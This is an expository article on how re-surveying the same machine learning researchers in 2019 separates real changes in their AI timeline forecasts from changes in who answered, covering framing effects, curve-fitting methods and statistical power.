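# Re-surveying the same machine learning researchers to see how their AI forecasts change

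## Why a survey average can move when nobody changes their mind

One way to forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) is to ask the people who build it. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, knew of 19 surveys in which respondents predicted when machines would reach something like human-level ability, the earliest from 1972. When a new survey yields a later or earlier date than the one before it, the experts may have changed their minds. But the two surveys usually reached different people, and a different group can produce a different date even if everyone in it thinks what they thought before.

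Asking the same people the same question again is a way to find out whether they have changed their minds. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2019 with researchers who had answered a survey in 2016. As far as they knew, nobody had done it before for forecasts of AI progress.

### The 2016 survey

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) reported the earlier survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. In May and June 2016 they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had papers at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) answered. Each respondent saw a random subset of the questions, which took about 12 minutes to answer. Some questions were about milestones, specific achievements such as folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee, or writing a bestselling novel. Others were about whole occupations, the chance of an explosive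 speed-up in technology, and whether advanced AI would turn out well or badly for humanity.

The most important question for comparing surveys was about high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* defines this as existing "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". (AI Impacts is the research project that ran the survey with academics from Oxford and Yale, and ESPAI stands for Expert Survey on Progress in AI.) Respondents had to ignore tasks for which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it.

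The survey team put this question in two ways, and gave each version to about half of the people. In the fixed-probabilities framing, a respondent filled in the number of years until high-level machine intelligence would exist with a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability. A sample question is: how many years until you expect a 50% probability of it existing? In the fixed-years framing the respondent filled in probabilities instead, for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead: how likely is it that it exists in 20 years? (The 40 was a typo for 50, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which gives the fuller results.)

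The two versions of the question should give consistent answers, since someone who expects an even chance in 40 years should also say that the probability at 40 years is 50%. Yet the median answer to the first version was 40 years, while the other half of respondents gave a median probability of only 30% for 40 years ahead. AI Impacts found that the fixed-years framing also produced later forecasts in most of the other timing questions, and Grace (2022) found the same pattern in a later survey. Nobody knows which framing yields better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues averaged over the two. A team that gave the fixed-years framing to more of its respondents would get a later date from people with identical views.

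To combine these answers into one forecast, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve of rising probability to each person's three answers (a gamma distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers) and then averaged the curves. The average reached 10% after nine years and 50% after 45 years, or about 2061. Respondents disagreed a great deal. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave an aggregate forecast of 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with undergraduate degrees from North America.

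### Fresh samples and returning respondents

To learn how such forecasts develop over time, a team can draw a fresh sample from the same kind of population each time, such as authors at the latest big conferences, or it can question the same people two or more times. The first design is a repeated cross-section and the second is a panel. A repeated cross-section is better for learning what machine learning researchers as a body expect now, because it includes new researchers, such as a doctoral student who published a first paper last year, whom a panel started in 2016 will never include. But it provides no link between individual answers in the first round and those in the second.

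Suppose half the researchers in a field expect high-level machine intelligence in 2050 and the other half expect it in 2070, so the mean forecast is 2060. Over the next few years the field grows, and most of the newcomers expect it in 2050, which makes the split 75 to 25 and the mean 2055. A reader of the two surveys would conclude that researchers had moved their forecasts five years earlier, but none of them did. The entire shift is sample change, a change in the group's forecast that arises because different people answered. There was no belief change, which is a change in what the same people forecast.

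The regional gap of 2016 suggests that this can matter in practice. Take 30 years and 74 years as if they were the answers of two uniform groups. An even mix of the two averages 52 years, and a mix of 75 to 25 in favour of the Asian-educated group averages 41. That is an 11-year swing from recruitment alone. (The sum is rough, because the real aggregate forecast averages curves and not dates.)

A difference between two samples does not shift the average forecast if it is unrelated to what people forecast. Grace and colleagues found that neither seniority nor citation count predicted a person's forecast, so a second survey that reached more professors and fewer students would probably have given much the same date. The 2016 team also compared its respondents with a random sample of people who had not replied, and argued that the traits it had measured could not be causing a large bias. It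 could not rule out bias from traits it had not measured.

An average can also stay the same when everyone changes their mind. If the 2050 camp in the evenly split field moved to 2070 and the 2070 camp moved to 2050, every forecast would shift by 20 years, but the mean would still be 2060. Someone comparing only the two averages would report that expert opinion was stable. Even in a panel, the analyst will see these changes only by comparing each person's answers, which requires matched respondents, people whose answers in both rounds can be linked.

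### Splitting the difference

A little bookkeeping separates the two effects, at least on paper. Let A be the forecast of a whole sample and R the forecast of the respondents who answer in both rounds, with 1 and 2 for the round. Then

A2 − A1 = (R2 − R1) + [(A2 − R2) − (A1 − R1)]

The R terms on the right cancel, so this is true of any four numbers whatever. Its use is in the grouping. On the left is the change that a reader sees when comparing two published surveys. The first term on the right is how far the returning respondents moved, which is their belief change. Inside the square bracket, A1 − R1 is how far the first sample as a whole stood from the people who would later return, and A2 − R2 is how far the second sample stands from those same people. If the two gaps are equal, the bracket is zero and the published change matches the belief change of the returning respondents. Some invented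 cases, all starting from a mean of 2060:

| What happened | A1 → A2 | R1 → R2 | R2 − R1 | Bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves, newcomers expect earlier dates | 2060 → 2055 | 2060 → 2060 | 0 | −5 |
| Everyone moves five years earlier | 2060 → 2055 | 2060 → 2055 | −5 | 0 |
| Returning respondents move later, newcomers expect earlier dates | 2060 → 2060 | 2060 → 2070 | +10 | −10 |
| The two camps swap places | 2060 → 2060 | 2060 → 2060 | 0 | 0 |

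A repeated cross-section cannot distinguish the first two cases. In the third, the average holds steady despite a ten-year shift among the people who answered twice. The last case shows that R is itself an average, so the formula cannot replace looking at individuals.

Besides sample change, the bracket can include, among other things, belief change among the people who did not come back. Suppose that the researchers who ignored the second invitation had shortened their forecasts for advanced AI much more than those who accepted it. R2 − R1 would not include that change, because R covers only those who returned. If the new sample reflects the same shift, it becomes part of the bracket and looks like an effect of recruitment. The first term therefore measures belief change only in the returning group. Extending it to everyone in the first round requires assuming that the people who dropped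 out changed their forecasts in about the same way.

Any change in the question between the two full samples also contributes to the difference between their averages, and wording can have a very large effect. In 2016, a subset of respondents forecast the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues call this question logically similar to the one about high-level machine intelligence, but the aggregate forecast was 122 years for full automation and 45 years for high-level machine intelligence. A change in who answers could not plausibly move a forecast by that much, and few changes of mind would.

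A similar problem had already complicated comparisons between the 2016 survey and earlier ones. Earlier surveys had put the 50% date for roughly comparable systems between 2035 and 2050, while the closest equivalent in 2016 was 2057. AI Impacts found the later date surprising after several years of fast progress, but less so because the 2016 survey used a new, more demanding definition. Both the respondents and the question had changed, and there is no way to tell afterwards how much of the difference came from each. The 2019 study has the same problem in its full samples, because Zhang and colleagues gave new respondents a new definition. They kept the 2016 definition for returning respondents, so R2 − R1 excludes the effect of the new wording, which falls in the bracket.

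Two smaller precautions apply to all four quantities. The analyst has to compute them by the same method, since different ways of combining the same answers can give different dates. The analyst also has to convert answers given as a number of years into calendar dates before subtracting them. A researcher who says "40 years" in both 2016 and 2019 has moved the forecast from 2056 to 2059.

### The same problem in economics

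Economists ran into this earlier, in quarterly surveys. Participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968, predict inflation and economic growth, and other economists routinely treat their average prediction as "the consensus". Clements (2021), in *Do Survey Joiners and Leavers Differ from Regular Participants?*, counted about 39 respondents per quarter between 1991 and 2014. An average of 1.4 joined and 1.4 left each quarter, which adds up to about 134 newcomers over the 96 quarters, more than three times the number who answer in a typical round. Newcomers also tended to join in waves.

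The standard reference on how changing membership affects the consensus forecast is Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011), who wrote about "a panel of changing composition". They argue that the usual practice of following the average from quarter to quarter mixes changes in what individual forecasters expect with changes in who the forecasters are. The two can't be separated without knowing how people come to join, skip or leave. In a passage Clements quotes, they say that to ignore the problem, one would have to assume that the organisers recruit at random from a stable population of forecasters, and that whether a recruit takes part in a given round is unrelated to what the recruit believes. They saw no evidence for either assumption. Clements mentions one finding that counts against the second. Response rates in the European Central Bank's version of the survey appear to be lower when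 uncertainty is higher, so uncertainty seems to affect who takes part.

Engelberg and colleagues recommend following each forecaster's own series of predictions. They drew an arrow for each person from the old forecast to the new one. For the quarters on either side of the attacks of September 11, 2001, nearly all the arrows for economic growth point downward, though some forecasters had become more certain of their prediction and others less. Such a plot shows whether people changed their minds and whether they moved in the same direction. If an analyst still wants an average, they advise taking it over a fixed sub-panel, so that both numbers come from the same people, as they do in R2 − R1.

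Evidence from economics is mixed on how much turnover matters in practice. Clements tested whether joiners and leavers forecast less accurately than the regulars. Both groups were worse at assigning probabilities to ranges of inflation. For economic growth he found little difference, except that leavers' single-number predictions were less accurate. Some of the differences shrank once he allowed for lasting differences between individuals. But accuracy is only indirect evidence, because two groups can be equally accurate while one errs high and the other errs low, and replacing one with the other would still move the average. More recently, Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026) showed that in the European survey, where participation varies a good deal from quarter to quarter, the standard ways of combining forecasts can produce jumps that come from changes in the panel's make-up and not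 from economic news.

In some surveys, most of the people who answer one round also answer the next. A survey of AI researchers that recruits people who published at the latest conferences may replace nearly all of its respondents at once, after years in which the field has grown and changed. The only group that stays the same in such a survey is the earlier respondents who agree to answer again.

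## How the 2016 respondents were asked again in 2019

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents of the 2016 survey, and 84 (24%) replied. The team could match 2016 and 2019 forecasts of high-level machine intelligence for 49 people, about one in seven of the original group, and forecasts of milestones for 41.

Not every reply produced a match, because respondents could skip questions and the team threw out answers that made no sense as a forecast, such as a probability that falls as the years go by. The 2016 design probably reduced the number of matches too, because Grace and colleagues had asked some people about the full automation of labour instead of high-level machine intelligence. The timing questions seem to have been the main limit, since 68 people said in both years how good or bad they expected advanced AI to be for humanity. Of the 49 matched respondents, 27 had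 the fixed-probabilities framing and 22 the fixed-years framing, and each person got the same framing both times.

Respondents answered the 2016 survey between 3 May and 28 June, and the 2019 survey ran from 16 September to 13 October. Zhang and colleagues put the gap at 3.35 years, from the middle of the first period to the median completion time in the second, and used this figure to line up the milestone forecasts from the two rounds.

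The team also recruited a new sample, inviting all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS. Of these, 524 (20%) responded and 296 gave usable forecasts. Another 214 skipped the forecasting questions, 12 gave probabilities that did not rise over time, and two typed text that the team could not interpret. A technical error left out some questions for part of this sample, so a few answers come from a corrected version the team sent in March 2020. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia (80% against 68%) and their work was cited less, but the team saw no worrying level of response bias.

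### Who came back

Many of the 2016 respondents did not answer again in 2019, but those who did resembled the rest in most of the traits that Zhang and colleagues could check. The two groups had nearly the same average citation count (2,687 and 2,729), had started their doctorates about a year apart, and were both around 95% male. However, only 14% of those who answered again had been undergraduates in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not. This difference remained significant after a Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers test many comparisons at once. It matters because region predicted a person's forecast in 2016, while citations and seniority did not.

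The team then ran a regression using all the traits together to predict who returned. No single predictor was significant after the correction, but the joint F-test, a test of whether the predictors as a set are related to returning, was significant at the 5% level. The paper's main text reports only the lack of significant individual predictors, so a reader could conclude that return was more or less random.

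These results are compatible. The regression included both countries and regions, so it counted a person with an American degree once under the United States and again under North America, and did the same for China and Asia. When predictors overlap like this, they share the credit and each one looks weak. The US coefficient was about two and a half times its standard error, which would pass an ordinary test but not the corrected one. Adding up the coefficients, someone with an American first degree was about 18 percentage points more likely to return than someone with a Chinese one, other traits being equal. (The regression table has no standard error for that difference.)

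The attrition analysis also covers a broader group than the 49 matched respondents. Its regression includes 472 people, more than the 352 the team recontacted, apparently because it includes anyone who completed some part of the 2016 survey. It counts a person as returning if they completed some part of the 2019 survey. If the 14% share also held among the 49, about seven of them had studied in Asia. An analyst could weight those seven more heavily to restore the 2016 mix, but the correction would then depend on very few people.

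Asian-educated researchers gave much earlier forecasts in 2016, so the shortage of them among the matched respondents makes the starting date later. The matched respondents' 2016 date was four years later than the full sample's. This difference need not distort the measured change. Suppose that Asian-educated researchers expect high-level machine intelligence in 2046 and everyone else expects it in 2076. If the first group makes up 30% of the full sample and 15% of those who return, the mean is 2067 for the full sample and 2071.5 for those who return. If everyone's forecast then moves ten years later, both means rise by ten years, so the change measured among the returning respondents is correct.

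The panel can misstate the shift if the two groups revise their forecasts differently. For example, if the Asian-educated researchers' forecasts move ten years earlier and the rest move ten years later, the mean forecast moves four years later in the full sample but seven years later among returning respondents, so the panel would overstate the shift.

Some evidence suggests that the regions did revise their forecasts differently in the longer run. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a 2023 survey, respondents who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else. In 2016, the gap between Asia and North America was 44 years. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because different people answered and the later figure compares Asia with all other regions, including Europe, whose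 forecasts had been closer to Asia's in 2016. Still, the narrowing is consistent with researchers educated outside Asia having shortened their forecasts more. These surveys can't show whether that had begun by 2019.

Returning respondents might also be unusual in ways other than region. People who enjoy thinking about AI forecasts may be more willing to fill in a second survey and quicker to update their views, and this wouldn't show up in any of the recorded traits.

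### Which questions stayed the same

| | 2016 | 2019, returning respondents | 2019, new respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence question | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | As in 2016 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median human paid to do them |
| Its fixed-years points | 10, 20, 40 years | 10, 20, 40 years | 10, 20, 50 years |
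| When a milestone counts | When it is feasible | When someone has achieved it and made it public | As for returning respondents |
| Milestone fixed-years points | 10, 20, 50 years | 1, 5, 10 years | 1, 5, 10 years |

For the returning respondents, Zhang and colleagues kept the definition of high-level machine intelligence, the framing and even the mistaken 40-year point. They also repeated the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.

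New respondents forecast human-level machine intelligence instead. The team tied "economically relevant" to O\*NET, a database of the tasks that current occupations require. Under the new definition, machines may fail at nearly a tenth of the tasks, only have to beat the median worker, and need not be cheaper. These differences lower the bar, which should make forecasts earlier. However, the text for new respondents omits the instruction about disruption and the reminder to think of feasibility and not adoption, which could make forecasts later. The net effect is impossible to determine from the wording alone.

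AI Impacts objected in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that Zhang and colleagues had changed so many questions, including the definition, that much of their data is not directly comparable with the 2016 or 2022 results. The objection is strong for the new sample, given how much small differences in wording had moved forecasts in 2016. It also applies to the milestones, but not to the panel's main question, which the same people answered under the same definition. In 2022, AI Impacts similarly gave earlier participants the questions they had received before, so that it could compare the same people over time.

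Even the main question was not asked in quite the same setting both times. In 2016, the question about high-level machine intelligence came first in a short survey about the future of AI. The 2019 survey also covered the ethics and governance of AI and researchers' views on immigration. What people have just been thinking about may affect their forecasts. Grace and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why people who first consider particular occupations then give such late dates for full automation. There is no direct evidence that the setting affected the panel's answers in 2019, but comparing the two rounds can't rule it out.

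The milestone was deliberately changed from a task being feasible to someone publicly achieving it. In 2016 a task was "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it within a year, whether or not any lab chose to. Outsiders would struggle to check that, but a public achievement is easier to verify. The new wording also allows a one-sided comparison. No one can achieve a task before it is feasible, so if the 2019 forecast for achievement is earlier than the 2016 forecast for feasibility, the forecasters must have become more optimistic. A later date is ambiguous, because respondents may just expect a delay between a task becoming feasible and a lab achieving it.

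The inference holds only if the task has not become easier, and some of the descriptions changed. The history essay went from high-school to college level, which makes an earlier date stronger evidence. But the 2016 version of the LEGO milestone required a machine to assemble any set with non-specialised robotics hardware, while the 2019 version, as Zhang and colleagues print it, allows specialised hardware. An earlier date for LEGO could therefore reflect the easier task. Because the fixed-years points also changed, only the ten-year point appears in both rounds, and the team could not test the raw milestone answers from that framing.

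### From three answers to one curve

Like the 2016 team, Zhang and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers, which puts the two framings on the same footing. On such a curve, the probability that the event has happened within t years is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) u^(k−1) e^(−u) du

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve end at 100%. The shape k governs how long the curve stays near zero before it climbs. The scale θ stretches it along the time axis, so doubling θ doubles every date. When k is a whole number, the curve describes the wait for k random steps in a row, each taking θ years on average.

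A computer then looks for the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the three answers. For example, an invented respondent gives 5, 17 and 39 years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. A curve with shape 1 and scale 25 has probabilities of 18%, 49% and 79% at those dates, and the squared differences from the respondent's probabilities add up to 0.019. With shape 2 and scale 10, the probabilities are 9%, 51% and 90%, and the sum falls to about 0.0001, so the second curve fits much better. The procedure is the same for someone with the fixed-years framing, except that the years are given and the probabilities are the answers.

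A curve with two parameters generally can't match three answers exactly. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined such fits in the 2023 survey and found that the least-squares rule sometimes matches two answers and nearly ignores the third. One respondent gave a 90% probability by 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Using a better rule, or more flexible curves that pass through all three points, hardly changed the aggregate forecast. This is only partly reassuring, because Adamczewski took the mean or median of people's probabilities, whereas Zhang and colleagues combined the fitted parameters themselves.

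Their method takes the median of everyone's shapes and, separately, the median of everyone's scales, and draws the group curve from those two numbers. Here are three invented respondents whose answers lie almost exactly on gamma curves:

| | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Shape | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 17 | 39 | 2 | 10 |
| Ben | 22 | 53 | 106 | 3 | 20 |
| Chloe | 26 | 55 | 100 | 4 | 15 |
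| Group, median parameters | 17 | 40 | 80 | 3 | 15 |
| Group, mean probabilities | 10 | 40 | 92 | – | – |

The group's curve takes its shape from Ben and its scale from Chloe, so it matches no one's forecast. It reaches 50% after 40 years, although two of the three people expect that to take more than 50 years. The last row uses the 2016 method, which averages the three probabilities at each year. This gives the same 50% date but a flatter curve, because Ana's probabilities raise the average in the early years and the other two people's lower it later. In their new sample, Zhang and colleagues also found that the two methods gave nearly the same 50% date and that the median parameters method gave a steeper curve. They attribute some of the steepness to the gamma distribution, which always reaches 100% eventually and so can't represent the view that the event may never happen.

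Combining the parameters separately can move the group's 50% date even when nobody's own 50% date has changed. Suppose Ben becomes less certain. He still expects an even chance in 53 years, but his 10% date moves from 22 years to 17 and his 90% date from 106 to 124. His curve now has a shape of 2 and a scale of about 32. The median shape falls to 2 and the median scale stays at 15, so the group's 50% date drops from 40 years to 25. Averaging the probabilities would have moved it by only about a year. With 49 people, one person has far less influence on the medians, but a widespread change in certainty could still show up as a change in the date.

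The team had planned to use the 2016 method and had posted a pre-analysis plan, a public record of how researchers intend to analyse their data, which keeps them from choosing a method after seeing its results. Zhang and colleagues disclosed the change and also ran the planned analysis as a check. They switched because earlier research had found that median parameters give more accurate forecasts. They also considered the new method simpler to compute, less sensitive to outliers and less likely to flatten the group's curve. Outliers are a concern in these data, where one set of answers has a median of 97 years and a mean above 11,000, but mainly when an analyst averages years. When an analyst averages probabilities, one person among 49 can shift the result for any given year by only about two percentage points.

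Zhang and colleagues had changed the method, so they also had to re-analyse the 2016 answers. This moved the full sample's 50% date for machine intelligence from 2061 to 2058. The new sample's date in 2019 was 2060, two years later than the 2016 date under the same method. Compared with the published 2016 figure, it would have seemed a year earlier.

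## What the matched forecasts showed

The 49 matched respondents pushed their forecast for high-level machine intelligence back by 14 years. Their aggregate forecast reached 50% probability in 2062 in the 2016 survey and in 2076 in the 2019 survey. Between the two full samples, the date moved by only two years, from 2058 to 2060. Zhang and colleagues used the median parameters method for all four dates, so a change of method cannot explain the difference.

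| Probability | Full samples, 2016 → 2019 | Returning respondents, 2016 → 2019 | A2 − A1 | R2 − R1 | Bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 → 2034 | 2037 → 2042 | +2 | +5 | −3 |
| 50% | 2058 → 2060 | 2062 → 2076 | +2 | +14 | −12 |
| 90% | 2106 → 2107 | 2105 → 2134 | +1 | +29 | −28 |

In the middle row, the returning respondents' date moved 14 years later between 2016 and 2019, but the new sample's date was only 2 years later than the full 2016 sample's. The 12-year difference (2 = 14 − 12) is the amount by which the gap between the returning respondents and the wider samples grew. The full sample's date was four years earlier than the returning respondents' in 2016, and the new sample's was 16 years earlier than theirs in 2019.

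Differences between the new and returning respondents probably explain part of the gap in 2019. About 39% of the new respondents had been undergraduates in Asia, compared with 14% of the returning ones. Within the new sample, Asian-educated researchers expected machine intelligence in about 38% fewer years than North American-educated ones. (The paper's text gives 49%, apparently because it treats a log-scale coefficient as a percentage.) If the same difference held among the returning respondents, the regional mix alone would put the new sample's date about six years earlier than theirs. This estimate is rough, and the regional difference would not be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

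The easier definition may explain much of the rest, but its share can't be calculated because no new respondent saw the old definition. Giving the old definition to a random half of the new sample would have made the calculation possible. The −12 also includes any belief change among the 2016 respondents who did not respond again.

### Could the shift be chance?

Even if the researchers' beliefs had not changed in three years, they would not all have given exactly the same answers twice, so the two group curves would have differed a little. A randomization test estimates how large a difference to expect. The analyst measures the gap between the 2016 and 2019 curves, then shuffles the labels "2016" and "2019" among the answers, redraws the curves and measures the gap again, repeating this many times. If the year made no difference, the real gap should be about as large as a typical shuffled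 one. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produced a gap at least as large as the real one.

Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between the two curves in two ways, both over the years 2019 to 2080. The Wasserstein metric, which is the area between the curves, was 6.46 years (p = 0.101). The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest vertical distance between them, was 18.7 percentage points, around 2075 (two-sided p = 0.111). A one-sided version, which counts only a shift towards later dates, gave p = 0.061. None of these results is significant at the usual 5% level.

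A p-value of 0.10 means that about one shuffle in ten produced a gap at least this large. This is weak evidence that the group's forecasts changed, and it is not evidence that they stayed the same. The abstract attributes the lack of significance to the small panel, which seems right, but the conclusion cites the returning respondents as support for a general finding of stability. It would be more accurate to say that no shift was detected among them.

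The tests also exclude everything after 2080, although the curves are still 18 points apart in that year. Averaged over the nine probabilities from 10% to 90%, the shift is about 15 years, so the area up to 2080 covers less than half of the difference. Some cut-off is reasonable, though, because the far end of a gamma curve depends heavily on the assumed shape.

In the full samples, the 2016 and 2019 curves were close. The largest vertical gap was 4.3 points, and the p-values were 0.60 for the area and 0.65 for the two-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. But the two surveys had different respondents and used different definitions, so we can infer little from this about whether beliefs changed.

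### The shift comes from one framing

Within the panel, the median answers under the two framings did not move in the same way:

| Framing | Question | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed years (22 people) | Probability within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
| | Probability within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| | Probability within 40 years | 22% | 10% |
| Fixed probabilities (27 people) | Years until 10% | 17 | 20 |
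| | Years until 50% | 47 | 40 |
| | Years until 90% | 97 | 100 |

Respondents given the fixed-years framing became much more sceptical, and their median probability for 40 years ahead fell by more than half. The other group's forecasts moved in no clear direction. Their median wait for a 50% probability fell by seven years, while the median waits for 10% and 90% each rose by three.

Zhang and colleagues tested each group with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes between paired answers by size, ignoring direction, and compares the total rank of the increases with that of the decreases. If people moved up and down about equally, the totals will be similar. Only the ranks count, so a respondent who answers "10,000 years" can't dominate the result. The team used a version that accounts for the dependence between the three pairs of answers each person supplied. The p-value was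 0.026 for the fixed-years framing and 0.86 for the fixed-probabilities framing.

So the statistical evidence that returning researchers lengthened their forecasts comes from 22 people. It is also weaker than the p-value of 0.026 suggests, because the team ran one test per framing and did not correct for multiple tests. With two tests, the Holm correction requires the smaller p-value to be at most 0.025, and the unrounded value of 0.0257 is slightly above that.

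The median 50% date among people who forecast it directly moved four years earlier, from 2063 (47 years away) in 2016 to 2059 (40 years away) in 2019. Their median 90% date moved about six years later, from 2113 to 2119, far less than the 29 years in the aggregate. Most of the aggregate shift must therefore come from the 22 people who never gave a 50% date, or from the way the method combines their curves with everyone else's.

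For those 22, the 50% date is mostly extrapolation. For an invented respondent who gave exactly the median answers both times, a gamma curve fitted to the first answers (2%, 10% and 22%) reaches 50% after roughly 85 years, and one fitted to the second (1%, 4% and 10%) reaches it after roughly 160. This person's forecast has moved by about 75 years at a point on the curve that none of the questions covered. The fall from 22% to 10% is a real change in the answers and is much more trustworthy than any date derived from it.

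### The starting point moves

Respondents gave all these answers relative to the day they took the survey. The rounds were 3.35 years apart, so someone who still expected the same date should have given a wait 3.35 years shorter in 2019. A test on the raw answers would count someone who gave the same wait both times as unchanged, even though their expected date had moved 3.35 years later.

The randomization tests avoid this problem because they compare curves over calendar years, but the signed-rank tests probably do not. Zhang and colleagues say they ran the signed-rank tests on raw data for the milestones. They only imply that they did the same for high-level machine intelligence, since they tested each framing separately, with three pairs of answers per person, and mention the 3.35-year adjustment only for milestone tables and figures.

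If the test used raw answers, the p-value of 0.86 means the fixed-probabilities group showed no detectable change in how many years away it thought high-level machine intelligence was. That would be compatible with its predicted dates moving about three years later. For the fixed-years group, adjusting for the three years between surveys would strengthen the result. "Within 40 years" meant by 2056 in the first survey and by 2059 in the second, so a person with unchanged beliefs should have given a slightly higher probability in 2019, but the typical answer was much lower.

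### Milestones

In the full samples, the date for machine intelligence barely changed, but the new respondents gave earlier 50% dates than the 2016 sample for 13 of the 18 milestones that appeared in both surveys. Their date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, was 29 years earlier. Their date was 25 years earlier for writing a bestselling novel and 12 years earlier for proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals.

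These earlier dates are more impressive because the 2019 wording required public achievement, which is a harder target than feasibility. In the new sample, an earlier date shows only that the 2019 respondents were more optimistic than the 2016 respondents, who were different people. It doesn't establish that researchers' beliefs have changed, although Zhang and colleagues write that it makes that certain.

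The count of 13 also depends heavily on the method. When the team averaged probabilities, as it had originally planned, only seven of the 18 milestones came earlier. Atari games are a good example. In 2016, the people who answered in years gave a median of ten years until an even chance that AI would outperform professional testers on all Atari games, and those who answered in probabilities gave a median of 50% within ten years. Both answers point to 2026. Averaging the probabilities gives 2025, but the median parameters method gives late 2033, and so a much larger shift to the 2019 date of 2024. (DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human Atari benchmark in March 2020.)

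The team tested individual milestones with the Wasserstein metric and found differences significant at the 5% level for Atari, the Putnam competition and grouping images of unseen objects. Averaging probabilities shrinks the shift to about two years for Atari and less than one year for grouping images. The forecast dates for the Putnam, novel and theorem milestones move at least 11 years earlier whether or not probabilities are averaged, so they are the best evidence that the new sample is more optimistic.

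The returning respondents gave earlier dates for only eight of the 18 milestones, or six if one averages their probabilities. Between one and ten people forecast each milestone, and a test of all the milestones together found no significant difference (p = 0.68 for the Wasserstein metric). The largest group, ten people, moved the date for human-level translation from 2023 to 2030. The wording had changed, so this does not necessarily mean they had become more pessimistic.

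The signed-rank test on the fixed-probabilities answers did find longer waits in 2019 (p = 0.042). The same ambiguity applies here. The test also treats each person's milestones as independent, so if people who are pessimistic about one task tend to be pessimistic about others, the true p-value is higher.

With so few people, one respondent can produce a dramatic result. The only matched person who gave years for the Putnam competition placed the 50% date 200 years away in 2016 and five years away in 2019.

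An even larger shift, in the other direction, comes almost entirely from the arithmetic used to combine the forecasts. Two returning respondents forecast when AI would group images of unseen objects, and their aggregate date went from 2038 to 2405. One had changed their estimate of the time until a 50% chance from 5 years to 10. The other had become more optimistic, raising the probability within ten years from 0% to 25%.

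The second person's 2019 answers were 10% within one year, 20% within five and 25% within ten. A gamma curve can fit this quick start and slow climb only with a very small shape parameter, about 0.4, and a very large scale, over 400 years. It reaches 50% after roughly 60 years. The other person's curve has a shape of about 4 and a scale of about 3 years. The group curve uses the median of each parameter, which for two people is halfway between their values. That gives it a shape of about 2 and a scale of over 200 years, so it takes almost 400 years to reach 50%, far longer than either person expected. Averaging their probabilities instead moves the date only from 2032.6 to 2033.3.

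Forecasts of earlier milestones and later human-level machine intelligence may be consistent. In the new sample, Zhang and colleagues found practically no relationship between the two kinds of forecast. Respondents who expected to wait twice as long for human-level machine intelligence expected to wait only about 5% longer for a given milestone, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.70). Researchers apparently did not see milestones such as a bestselling novel or a Putnam score as steps toward machines that can do nearly everything.

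### Whether the outcome would be good

Both surveys also asked how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be for humanity in the long run. Respondents split 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". To get one number per person, the team scored the outcomes from 2 down to −2 and weighted each score by the probability the respondent gave that outcome. The average was about 0.5 in 2016, halfway between neutral and "on balance good".

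Across all 727 answers from 659 people, the average rose by 0.09 in 2019 (p = 0.08). Among the 68 people who answered both times, it fell by 0.006 (p = 0.94). The slight rise in optimism could therefore reflect a change in who responded or an effect of the new definition. But the standard error for the 68 is 0.092, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.19 to +0.18, so the data are also consistent with a rise of 0.09 among the returning respondents.

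## What a panel of 49 leaves uncertain, and what later surveys add

The margin of error on the question about good and bad outcomes was already wide with 68 respondents. The panel that forecast when high-level machine intelligence would arrive had only 49, and their answers ranged from a few years to many thousands of years.

A simple calculation shows how this affects the chance of detecting a change. Suppose an analyst subtracts each person's 2016 date for a 50% probability from their 2019 date and tests whether the average change differs from zero. The standard error of that average is the spread of the individual changes (their standard deviation) divided by 7, the square root of 49. The result is significant at the 5% level if the average is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The table covers three possible spreads, assuming a true average shift of 14 years. It is only an illustration,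 because the spreads are invented and Zhang and colleagues tested whole curves rather than average dates.

| Spread of individual changes | Standard error with 49 people | Chance of detecting a 14-year shift | People needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 years | 5 years | 80% | 49 |
| 70 years | 10 years | 29% | 196 |
| 140 years | 20 years | 11% | 784 |

With a spread of 70 years, a panel of 49 would fail to detect a real 14-year shift about 70% of the time. Doubling the spread quadruples the number of people needed to detect the same shift.

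The p-value of 0.10 gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. In a simple test like this one, it means that the 14-year shift is about 1.64 standard errors, so the standard error would be about 8.5 years. The 95% interval would then run from about 3 years earlier to 31 years later, which includes no change.

Only 259 people in the 2016 group answered this question, which limited how large a panel more reminders could have produced. The 49 matched respondents are 19% of those 259. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,714 people answered it, so recontacting them at the same success rate would produce a panel of more than 300.

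### Revised forecasts and inconsistent answers

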